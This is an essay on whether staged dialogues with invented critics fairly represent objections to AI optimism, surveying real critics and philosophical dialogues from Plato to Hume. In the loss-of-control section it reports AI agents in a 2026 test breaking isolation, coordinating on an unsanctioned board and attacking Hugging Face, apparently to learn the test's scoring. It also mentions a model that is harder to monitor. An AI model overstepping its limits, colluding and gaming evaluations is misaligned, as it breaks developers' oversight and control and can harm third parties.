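# Whether staged dialogues with invented critics fairly represent objections to AI optimism

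## What is a staged dialogue, and what do real critics of AI optimism say?

A staged dialogue is a written conversation in which one author scripts every speaker. Plato wrote them, and writers on artificial intelligence still do, often to answer objections. The inventor Ray Kurzweil puts imagined conversations into his books about the future, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an essay in which a believer and a sceptic argue over the pace of AI progress. An invented critic is the speaker who objects in such a text, or the unnamed person introduced in ordinary prose with "some will say". An invented critic may lose the argument because the author is right or because the author gave the critic little to say, and readers can tell which only if they know what real critics say.

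A made-up example shows how much the author controls:

> "AI will cure most diseases within ten years," said the optimist. "But a computer can only do what its programmers tell it to do," said the critic. "People said that about chess, and then the computers won." "I suppose they did," said the critic.

The author chose the optimist's claim and also chose the objection, an old one that few working critics would now open with. The author then picked a rebuttal to fit that objection, and decided that the critic would give way. A better-informed critic would have caused more trouble. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take up the same claim about disease and consider a different reply: AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but the slow part is clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Chess is no answer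 to that. (Kapoor and colleagues give this reply to an unnamed "someone with the opposite view", so critics of AI optimism invent speakers too.)

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI published an unscripted discussion between two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, about when AI would push economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett's median estimate was 10 to 15 years away and Erdil's was about 35. Erdil argued that the enormous differences in people's chess ability suggest that evolution never optimised humans for the game. Barnett took this as a point about inefficient computing, so Erdil corrected him and explained it again. An invented critic can correct only the misunderstandings that the author has already noticed.

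Some cases fall in between. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students at Boston University, wrote an essay against bad criticisms of AI that states each objection as a short speech by critics in general and then answers it. The speeches have no named speaker, but parts of them come from real people, including the writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web.

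"AI optimism" names two beliefs. Capability optimism is the view that AI will advance fast, and outcome optimism is the view that its effects will be good. Many people hold both, but neither implies the other. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, the journalist Piper (2025) complains that people who dislike AI tend to conclude that it must be useless, when these are separate questions. She describes a chart, based on an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, with three possible paths for income per person. It rises roughly tenfold by 2034 on one path, falls to zero on another because humanity is extinct, and continues its existing trend on the third. A forecaster who takes the first path seriously and one who takes the second seriously can agree entirely about capability, so someone who predicts extinction is a capability optimist in this sense.

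Two technical practices, AI debate and red-teaming, also produce opposition on demand. In AI debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, whose verdict is used to evaluate or train them. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find the right answer alone can recognise it when each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system or plan for failures. When it is automated, a language model acts as the attacker and writes the hostile prompts.

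Five objections recur in the writing of real critics, but no one critic holds all five. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told the newspaper Libération that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that the alarm about it does harm (interview by Cerf, 2026, in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He therefore disagrees with critics who fear loss of control as firmly as he does with Silicon Valley. Some people described as critics reject the label. When the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge praised the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as one of the most valuable AI sceptics, she replied in the comments that she would rather be considered an AI scientist, whose job is to test claims, especially her own. An invented critic who voices all five objections will contradict himself, and the author can then take credit for pointing out the contradiction.

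### Objection 1: current methods have limits that more data and computing power will not remove

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has pressed this objection since the 1990s. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he recalls a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number goes in. He used only even numbers, written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so nothing in the training data showed that the last digit could be a 1. The networks had fitted their examples without learning the rule. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), Marcus argues more generally that neural networks generalise within the range of data they were trained on and tend to break down outside it. He applies this point to large language models (LLMs),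 the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, has a related theory. As The Algorithmic Bridge summarises it, intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, not skill at a particular task. Chollet proposes using an LLM's intuition to guide a search over computer programs. In a 2024 remark about the industry's fixation on LLMs, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived the remark this October.

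This objection is to optimism about AI's capabilities, and its testable forms have done badly. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) argued that no amount of training data would give LLMs a true understanding of multiplication, citing a model with 2 billion parameters that still got long multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. One can still maintain that such systems do not *truly* understand multiplication, but the claim then predicts nothing about what they will fail to do.

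Results on Chollet's own tests show a similar pattern. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that the solver has not met before. When *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) appeared in May of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, and the paper generally treated anything under 5% as noise. On 4 December 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released the results of its yearly competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. Entries have to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an open model, four graphics processors and twelve hours.

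ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a harder test in which the player gets small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributed the gap between AI and people partly to AI's weakness at exploring, revising hypotheses and planning under uncertainty. Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

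Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbolic rules. Marcus (2026), who has campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, calls this extraordinarily vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Frieder's agents write and test programs, which is close to what Chollet recommended. So Marcus and Chollet may have been right about the ingredients of a capable system, but that concerns how the systems work, and a capability optimist's case requires only that they do.

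A narrower objection still holds, and a fair invented critic would raise it in December 2026. AI does best where someone can check the answer, and it may do much worse on open-ended work. Marcus expects "loads of problems" there. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between the two kinds of task, and in their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Much else in AI changed within months that year, so these early results are better evidence about what AI can do now than about any permanent limit. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell set out her view that AI does not think or reason as humans do. High scores do not refute that view, since a system can reach a right answer in an unfamiliar way.

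### Objection 2: AI will spread through the economy slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. The two distinguish stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption, in which people and firms decide to use the products, moves only as fast as human habits and organisations change. They therefore expect economic and social transformation to come "on the timescale of decades", however quickly laboratories develop new methods.

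The objection is compatible with capability optimism in the strict sense. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today, and Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They reject the inference that rapid progress in the laboratory will bring rapid change outside it, and so they also reject the outcome optimist's timetable. People on both sides have missed this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may not have understood it. An opponent who answers them with a benchmark score may not have understood it either.

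The objection still stands, but it is contested, and its holders now attach a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, and he names recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, as the leading candidate. He adds that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, which does not refute the argument. The more serious reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the bottlenecks itself. In clinical trials, for example, better AI does not make a patient's five-year outcome arrive any sooner, but regulators could come to accept other evidence, such as computer simulation, and Kapoor and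 colleagues themselves want research on how to make that possible. The dispute is over how fast institutions can change, which no result in mathematics will settle.

### Objection 3: the economic gains will be modest

The economist Daron Acemoglu put a number on this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the effect on total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The formula is short: multiply the share of tasks that AI will take over or assist by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, and supposed that firms could profitably use it for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested labour savings of around 27%. Since labour is only a little over half of costs, the overall saving per task is about 14.4%. Then

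0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a gain of 0.66% over a whole decade. He then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn.

This objection to outcome optimism concerns the size of the expected benefit. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs come from studies of AI from 2023 and earlier, and they look low today. If firms could use AI profitably on every exposed task, the same saving would yield about 2.9%, which is over four times as much but still far below a tenfold rise in income. Reaching the optimists' numbers requires adding what the formula leaves out, above all new products and faster science. The real disagreement is about these additions, and an invented critic who says only that AI is overhyped never addresses them.

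In the Epoch AI conversation, Erdil explained why brilliance in mathematics need not help much. Economies pay mathematicians very little in total, and mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks. He put more weight on ordinary competence, such as carrying out a plan and adapting it when something goes wrong. But he also conceded that he had underestimated how fast AI companies would grow. In 2023 he thought the leading ones might take ten years to reach revenues of $30 billion or $100 billion a year, and by 2025 he expected them to get there in 2028 or 2029. He treated the revenue growth as the most informative evidence of the period. Revenue does not measure productivity, but customers do not usually spend many times more on something that saves them nothing.

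Marcus's financial objection sounds like Acemoglu's but differs from it. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI companies all use similar techniques, that competition has driven prices down, and that the companies still struggle to make a profit. He points to Nvidia's 29% fall over six months, but admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. Even if he is right about the companies, low prices are good for their customers, and a crash in AI shares would not change Acemoglu's estimate.

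### Objection 4: AI will destroy jobs and concentrate power

Kumar and colleagues dismiss several popular complaints about AI, but among the better ones they include the worry that mass unemployment might come too quickly for the economy to adapt, creating a permanent underclass, and that the people who control the technology might hold enormous, unchecked power over everyone else. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from history in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology has often enriched the people who directed it, and that prosperity spread more widely when others had the strength to demand a share. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan make a similar argument about AI research. They think too much of it aims to replace human labour and too little aims to help people do their jobs, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of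 computer science.

All of this bears on outcome optimism. The part about jobs is stronger if capability optimism is correct, and some optimists say it themselves. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, has predicted that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The evidence for such losses is thin so far. Even Marcus, who has no wish to flatter the industry, writes in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026) that effects on employment have been more modest than some people expected. Kumar and colleagues say they do not know whether automation is causing large-scale disruption. If Objection 2 is right, sudden mass unemployment is unlikely, though a slow loss of work remains possible.

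The part of the objection about power doesn't depend on a sudden event or an especially clever machine. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will behave like earlier technologies, expect it to bring the same harms those technologies brought under capitalism, including inequality. An author who refutes every forecast of mass unemployment therefore still hasn't answered this half of the objection.

### Objection 5: humans may lose control of AI

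Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state the extreme version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, an AI better than humans at nearly every mental task. They argue that developers train an AI until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and that many different goals could produce the same behaviour. In their view, a superintelligence with goals even somewhat different from ours would have uses for the resources we live on, and we could not stop it or try again. They conclude that governments should halt work on superintelligence by international agreement.

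Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, shares the worry but does not think doom is certain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, attributes the danger to agency, meaning an AI's capacity to plan and pursue goals on its own, and warns of a possibly irreversible loss of human control. It proposes an alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. An author who wants to answer Bengio has to say why companies should build agents when such an alternative might exist. A reply to a critic who thinks doom is certain does not address that question.

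Both versions oppose outcome optimism, and both assume very capable AI. They are awkward for an author who has just answered Objection 1 with a list of AI's recent triumphs, because every item on the list supports the premise that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on.

By the autumn of 2026, the risk of extinction was the most prominent public objection to AI optimism. Jordan complained to Cerf that talk of extinction had come to dominate the discussion after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September. Jordan objects to the premise that AI could cause extinction. He also describes many of the people who discuss it as young, naive and without engineering experience, but those traits would not make them wrong.

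The summer's events are better evidence. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. This counts heavily against the assumption that AI systems will stay inside the limits their developers set, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The signs from newer models are mixed. In his notes on GPT-6 Astra, Marcus relays reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors but easier to align.

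## What have philosophers said about authors who write both sides?

Plato wrote philosophy as conversation in Athens in the fourth century BC, usually with his teacher Socrates as the main speaker. In the early dialogues, Socrates asks someone a question such as what courage is, then gets them to agree to other claims until these contradict their answer. Scholars call this procedure the elenchus. Plato wrote both the questions and the answers, so he could make a refutation as easy as he liked. Several of his characters object to this, so he seems to have expected readers to object too.

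### Complaints inside Plato's dialogues

The most exact complaint is made in Plato's *Theaetetus* on behalf of Protagoras, a professional teacher who had died. Protagoras had taught that each person is the measure of what is, so that whatever appears to you is so for you. Socrates connects this doctrine with the theory that knowledge is perception. He asks a boy, Theaetetus, whether someone can remember a thing without knowing it, and the boy says no. But a man who shuts his eyes still remembers what he saw and no longer perceives it, so on this theory he remembers it without knowing it. This contradicts the boy's answer, so the theory appears to fail.

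Socrates then imagines Protagoras protesting that Socrates frightened a child and made a laughing-stock of someone who wasn't there. Protagoras would insist that a refutation counts against him only if the person answering gives the replies he would give. Otherwise it refutes only that person. And Protagoras would have replied differently. He would have denied that the memory of a feeling is anything like the feeling. He would have been willing to say that one person can know and not know the same thing. If pressed, he would have asked whether someone who has changed is still the same person. That last reply is rather desperate, but any of the three would have delayed the refutation, and the boy thought of none of them.

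Protagoras's rule is a good test for invented critics. A critic passes if someone who really holds the view would have said the line at which the critic gives way. The invented critic in the previous section fails at "I suppose they did", because a real one would have moved on from chess to clinical trials.

The protest itself has an obvious weakness, because Socrates made it up and Plato made up Socrates's speech. Socrates admits that Protagoras would have defended himself more magnificently. He then asks Theodorus, an elderly mathematician and a friend of Protagoras, to answer in the boy's place. Theodorus was the best available substitute for Protagoras, but he would have preferred to watch, and had already declined once because he did not want to help refute a friend or argue against his own convictions.

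Adeimantus makes a different complaint in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates has been arguing that philosophers should rule. Adeimantus grants that nobody can answer him, but says that his listeners feel each question leading them a little astray, until the small errors add up to a great defeat. He compares them to weak draughts players whom a stronger player shuts in until they have no move left, and says they may be right even though they have no reply.

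A critic can reasonably doubt an argument's conclusion without being able to say which step is wrong. Suppose you are 95% sure of each of fifteen steps, and the steps are independent. Your confidence that all fifteen are correct should be about 46% (0.95^15). An author who makes a critic concede as soon as the critic runs out of replies has ignored this kind of doubt.

Adeimantus also has evidence. He says that most people who study philosophy for too long become strange or worse, and that even the best of them become useless to their cities. Socrates agrees that the best are useless and sets out to explain why. So the complaint changes the course of the conversation, which few objections by invented critics do.

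In Plato's *Gorgias*, the critic stops cooperating. Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, holds that a man should let his desires grow as strong as possible and then satisfy them. Socrates wears him down with questions that Callicles calls petty and unimportant. When Callicles balks, the orator Gorgias tells him to let Socrates refute him however he chooses, since Callicles's reputation is not at stake. Eventually Callicles announces that he doesn't care what Socrates says, that he answered only to please Gorgias, and that Socrates could answer his own questions.

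Socrates then answers his own questions. He asks whether pleasure is identical with goodness, and replies: "Not the same, as Callicles and I agreed." But Callicles has just explained that he was not answering sincerely, and Socrates had earlier told him that he would be no fit partner if he spoke against his convictions. Socrates does invite anyone present to interrupt and refute him. Still, for a few pages Plato shows one person supplying both voices, as always happens in a staged dialogue, and the argument runs much more smoothly that way.

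### Did Plato treat the losers fairly?

For a long time most scholars sided with Socrates. *Cross-Examining Socrates* (Beversluis 2000) is a book-length defence of the people he refutes. Beversluis argues that they are not stupid and that their views are often more defensible than commentators have thought. They are also at a disadvantage, because the typical respondent joins in without knowing the rules or that the purpose is to refute him. Socrates flatters some of them into taking part, including Euthyphro, a self-appointed expert on religion who believes he can be of real help. Each premise looks like a truism when Socrates proposes it, and by the time the respondent sees where it leads, he has already agreed to it. The respondents are youths, professional men such as generals and orators, and prosperous owners of businesses or farms, and none of them is a philosopher.

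Other authors have done worse than Plato, whose weaker characters at least argue back. Beversluis describes a dialogue on free will by Augustine, the Christian theologian, in which the second speaker, Evodius, says less and less and is absent from the last nineteen pages. Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop, wrote a partner named Boso, who already believes the conclusion and wants only to hear the reasons. Boso thanks Anselm for his answers and feels ashamed of having asked.

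McPherran, in a review of Beversluis's *Cross-Examining Socrates*, says the book attacks a "standard picture" that takes Socrates's account of himself at face value. The reviewer for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2001) admired the book but expected some scholars to reject its conclusions. A good defence of a losing speaker can count for or against the dialogue's author. If Beversluis found the better arguments in what the characters already say, Plato gave them a stronger case than readers had noticed, but if Beversluis had to supply those arguments himself, Plato gave them a weaker case than he could have. The answer probably varies from one dialogue to the next.

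Cayer's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Plato's Criticism of Socrates*, offers evidence in Plato's favour. It examines four dialogues in which a character openly criticises Socrates, and concludes that the critics get details wrong but are on the right track. Cayer argues that Callicles is wrong to recommend the life of a tyrant but right that Socrates knows too little about human affairs to make anything more just. If so, Plato let the loser be right about something important, which an author who wanted only an easy victory would have had no reason to do.

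All this assumes that Plato holds the views Socrates successfully defends, which scholars dispute. Murphy (2024), in *A Defense of "Author's Mouthpiece"*, separates three positions. On the strongest version of what he calls the Dialogical Assumption, a dialogue is fiction, and fiction writers do not speak in their own voices, so nothing Socrates says counts as Plato's opinion. On a weaker version, a character can speak for the author, but only where outside evidence confirms it. On the Dogmatic Assumption, which Murphy defends, readers can work out Plato's views from what his leading speakers say.

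Murphy's main evidence is how Greeks of Plato's time read. Socrates blames the playwright Aeschylus for lines spoken by a goddess in one of his plays, and blames Homer for something Achilles says. Murphy counts 85 places in the works attributed to Plato where a speaker treats a character's words as the poet's own. This evidence is somewhat circular, because we can infer that Plato read the way Socrates does only if we already treat Socrates as a guide to Plato. Aristotle is a better witness, because he studied under Plato for about twenty years, and he reports proposals that Socrates makes in the *Republic* as Plato's own. Murphy holds that Plato's leading speakers express Plato's views under certain conditions but are always characters as well. He does not claim that Plato endorsed every line.

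The answer affects how much a reader can blame an author for a weak critic. If nobody in a dialogue speaks for the author, the critic's defeat may be part of the story, as it might be in a play. A writer who has argued for the winning side elsewhere under his own name cannot use that excuse. Even under the weaker Dialogical Assumption, those other writings would count as evidence.

### When the opponent was a real person

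Some authors have written lines for opponents who existed, so their versions can be compared with the record. Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) has three speakers. Salviati argues that the Earth moves around the Sun, Simplicio defends Aristotle and a motionless Earth, and Sagredo is an intelligent layman who usually ends up agreeing with Salviati. The name Simplicio recalls Simplicius, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, and also suggests a simpleton. He brings real books by Galileo's opponents into the discussion, so he is not pure invention. But the two systems in the title are those of Ptolemy and Copernicus, and by 1632 many capable opponents preferred a third, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. This system, proposed by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, fitted what Galileo had seen of Venus through his telescope, unlike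 Ptolemy's. It was the best available rival to Galileo's view, but no speaker in the *Dialogue* properly defends it.

Galileo also let Salviati win with a mistaken argument. Salviati's favourite proof that the Earth moves is that its motion stirs the seas and so causes the tides. The tides come mainly from the pull of the Moon, an influence that Salviati dismisses as childish when he mentions that the astronomer Johannes Kepler believed in it. At the end Simplicio objects that God could have moved the waters in some other way, so the tides do not prove that the Earth moves. Pope Urban VIII had wanted this objection in the book. Galileo's enemies reportedly told the pope that Simplicio was a portrait of him, and in 1633 the Inquisition forced Galileo to renounce his view. Simplicio was right to doubt the proof from the tides, but Galileo gave him no way to press the doubt because he did not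 share it.

A century later, an opponent replied in print. Bernard Mandeville's *The Fable of the Bees* carried the motto "Private Vices, Publick Benefits" and argued that a rich and powerful society depends on behaviour that Christian morality condemns. In 1732 the philosopher George Berkeley published *Alciphron*, a set of dialogues against freethinkers. Lysicles, one of the freethinkers in the dialogues, puts forward some of Mandeville's ideas, and is also an atheist and a revolutionary who wants to abolish social ranks. Mandeville replied the same year in *A Letter to Dion*, addressing Berkeley by the name of a character in the dialogues.

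Mandeville complained that Berkeley's second dialogue contained no real quotation from his book. He wrote that the opinions it attacked were either invented by his enemies or spitefully inferred from things he had said innocently. With elaborate politeness, he assumed that Berkeley could not have read the *Fable*, since an honest man who had read it would never have written such a thing. He had a strong case on at least one point. Lysicles says that all will be well if people leave nature at full freedom to work in her own way. But Mandeville's preface compares laws and government in a society to life itself in an animal's body, and he had also explained that private vices become public benefits only through "the dexterous Management of a skilful Politician". Lysicles's version omits the politician's role, which is most of the theory.

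Mandeville was not an impartial judge of his own meaning, however. The *Letter* presents him as a friend of strict virtue who merely observed that virtue and wealth conflict. Jacob Viner argues in his introduction to a 1953 reprint that this strictness was a sham that let Mandeville mock both stern and easygoing moralists. If Viner is right, Berkeley misreported the doctrine but understood its author fairly well. Berkeley's account of the *Fable* was "not unfair" according to his editor, T. E. Jessop, but Mandeville's editor, F. B. Kaye, thought that critics like Berkeley had abandoned logic. Viner placed the truth somewhere between these two views.

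It is also unclear whether Berkeley meant Lysicles to be Mandeville. Berkeley was attacking freethinkers in general, but Mandeville took every one of Lysicles's opinions as a charge against himself. A composite critic makes this confusion almost inevitable. Nobody can call the whole portrait false, because somebody holds each opinion in it, yet anyone who recognises one opinion as his own appears to hold the rest. Lord Hervey, a politician who wrote about the quarrel at the time, blamed the dialogue form. He thought a writer of dialogues would state the opposing case either so strongly that he had trouble refuting it or so weakly that it was not worth answering.

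Berkeley had written a fairer critic in his earlier *Three Dialogues* (1713), where Hylas defends the existence of matter against Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley. Beversluis praises Hylas as a genuine opponent with strong opinions and clear objections. He also praises Philonous for giving Hylas time to review the arguments and refusing to put words into his mouth, though Berkeley wrote both parts. The same author could write one fair critic and one whose fairness is doubtful, so Hervey was too hard on the dialogue form.

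Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz limited his freedom to invent his critic's words by working from a real book. His *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he wrote mostly between 1703 and 1705, goes through John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* section by section. A speaker named Philalethes quotes or closely paraphrases Locke, and Theophilus gives Leibniz's comments. Mandeville's complaint about missing quotations would not apply to this dialogue. Leibniz also advised readers to judge Locke's views only from Locke's own book.

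This solves only half the problem, because Philalethes can repeat Locke's arguments but has none of Locke's answers to Leibniz's replies. Locke had argued that the mind contains no innate truths, because children do not know them. If being born able to learn a truth were enough to make it innate, he added, every truth we ever learn would be innate. Leibniz replies that the mind is like a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules, so it tends towards some truths in particular. Locke's book contains no answer to this comparison, because he wrote it before Leibniz thought of it. Philalethes therefore has to let the matter drop or say something that Leibniz made up. Leibniz had sent Locke some earlier comments and never got a proper reply. When Locke died in 1704, Leibniz put the manuscript aside because he was unwilling to publish a refutation of an author who could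 no longer respond. It appeared only in 1765, after Leibniz had also died.

### Hume's proposal and Mill's demand

David Hume knew the problem from writing his own dialogue, *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. In it, Cleanthes argues that the order of the world shows that an intelligent being designed it. Philo, a sceptic, attacks the argument. Demea, a more traditional believer, thinks that God's nature is beyond human understanding. In 1751 Hume sent a sample to his friend Gilbert Elliot, a Scottish lawyer who was more religious than he was. Burton prints Hume's letter to Elliot of 10 March in *Life and Correspondence of David Hume*.

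Hume suggested that the best way to compose a dialogue would be for two people who disagree about an important question to write the parts alternately and reply to each other. They would then avoid the "vulgar" (common) error of "putting nothing but nonsense into the mouth of the adversary", and the speakers would sound like different people. If he and Elliot had lived closer together, Hume would have played Philo, a part he admitted he could have supported "naturally enough", and Elliot would have played Cleanthes.

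Hume told Elliot that Cleanthes was the hero and that he would very much welcome anything that strengthened that side. He pointed out that people have a strong tendency to see design in nature, but they also see faces in the moon and human figures in the clouds, so Cleanthes needed a reason to trust the first tendency and not the second. In a postscript, Hume also asked why the world's resemblances to things other than human works don't seem to weaken the argument more. An author who merely wanted to look fair would hardly have told his opponent which gaps in the argument to fill.

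In his next letter, Hume regretted that Elliot had kept the papers because he was busy, not because he was working on the argument. According to the editor's note in *Letters to Gilbert Elliot (extracts)* (Hume, 2012), Elliot's eventual response only echoed what Cleanthes already says in Part 3, that the sight of order in nature produces belief in a designer with a force like that of sensation. Elliot also strongly advised Hume against publishing the work. Hume kept revising it alone, and it came out in 1779, three years after his death.

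Leibniz and the English theologian Samuel Clarke had already tried something close to Hume's plan, in letters. In 1715 and 1716 they each wrote five papers on space, time and God. Neither could choose the other's objections or make him give way. The exchange ended with Clarke's fifth paper because Leibniz died.

John Stuart Mill made Hume's advice to authors a requirement for anyone who wants to hold an opinion rationally. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. He says they must hear the opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them", who defend them in earnest and as well as they can, and not just from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. Otherwise they will never feel the full force of the difficulty, and their opinion may be false for all they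 know.

Elliot's failure shows that sincerity is not enough. He believed in design, but he gave Cleanthes nothing that a sceptic had not already written. A sincere believer may be lazy or busy, or may never have had to defend the belief against anyone clever. But a believer has a reason to keep looking for a reply after the author would be content to stop. It would take experiments, which Mill did not have, to show whether sincere dissent has better effects on a group than assigned dissent.

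Mill also made an exception that suits writers of dialogues. If an important truth has no opponents, he says, we must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that the most skilful devil's advocate could find. (A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a view, whatever he or she believes.) Mill admired Plato's dialogues because they made difficulties as vivid to learners as a determined opponent would. But his exception applies only when opponents are lacking, and AI optimism has living critics who publish constantly. A writer may have good literary reasons for inventing a critic, but can't justify it by a lack of real ones.

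### What one author can do with two voices

One reason to write both sides is that a dialogue can show how someone who holds a view would answer objections to it, and Hume's *Dialogues* are the best place to test this. Cleanthes first argues that the world resembles a machine, so its cause probably resembles the maker of a machine. Philo objects that we infer a builder from a house because we have seen people build houses, and no one has seen anybody make a world. Cleanthes replies that if books grew and reproduced like plants, we would still conclude that the first ones came from a mind, even if we had never seen anyone write a book. The narrator reports that Philo was "a little embarrassed and confounded". Cleanthes's second argument is better than his first, and the reader can see which objection forced him to find it.

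The form also lets readers check each step, because every premise comes up as a separate question that somebody has to accept. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates gets Callicles to agree that nobody can fare well and fare ill at once. But a thirsty man who drinks feels pain and pleasure at once, so Socrates concludes that pleasure is not the same as faring well. Callicles says he cannot follow these subtleties, but a reader may find a reply. A shop can take in money and pay it out on the same day, and although it cannot make both a profit and a loss that day, profit is still income minus costs. Faring well might likewise be a surplus of pleasure over pain, in which case a slightly revised version of Callicles's view survives. Plato did not give Callicles this reply, but he set out the steps plainly enough for a reader to see where it fits. Readers cannot check an argument this way if the author skips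 the steps and has the critic say only "I see your point."

Hume also used the dialogue form to leave a question open. His narrator says that reasonable people may differ where no one can reasonably be positive, and warns that dialogue writers tend to produce a teacher and a pupil. Hume avoided this with Cleanthes. At the end of Part 7, after Philo has suggested that the world might just as well have grown like a plant, Cleanthes admits that he cannot solve such difficulties on the spot but remains sure that Philo is wrong. This is Adeimantus's position, and Hume lets him keep it. In the last part, Philo himself grants that the cause of order in the universe probably has some remote likeness to human intelligence, and scholars still argue about whether he means it. The narrator declares Cleanthes the winner, but the narrator is Cleanthes's pupil. Burton thought that Hume sympathized mostly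 with Cleanthes, while many later readers have been sure that Philo speaks for Hume.

Beversluis calls all three speakers intellectual equals, which seems too generous to Demea. Demea's main argument, that a chain of causes must depend on something that exists necessarily, closely resembles one that Clarke had defended at length. Hume gives it a single short part, and Cleanthes rebuts it in a few paragraphs. For much of the book Philo pretends to be Demea's ally. Demea notices only in Part 11 and soon finds an excuse to leave. Hume had asked a believer to help him with Cleanthes, but in the letters to Elliot he asked for no help with Demea, the speaker he treats worst.

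## When is an invented critic unfair?

Berkeley altered Mandeville's doctrine before attacking it, and Galileo attacked Ptolemy's system instead of Tycho Brahe's stronger one. Talisse and Aikin, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), treated faults like these as two forms of the straw man fallacy. In the representation form, as Ribeiro summarises it in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), an arguer misstates the strength of an opponent's particular argument. In the selection form, also from Ribeiro's summary, the arguer picks a relatively weak opponent and so misstates the strength of the opposition in general.

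The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey now call the selection form a weak man. They also recognise the hollow man, a silly position that an author makes up and attributes to opponents too vague to identify. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they write that the phrase "some say" often signals a hollow man. It is hard to accuse an author of lying about people the author has not named.

An objection from Gary Marcus can illustrate all three. In the December 2024 Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the technology journalist Casey Newton accused critics outside the AI industry of believing that "AI is fake and sucks". Marcus had written in an emailed reply to Newton's questions that AI would definitely improve, but that generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, might or might not. If it did, he wrote, the cause would probably be something besides more data and computing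 power.

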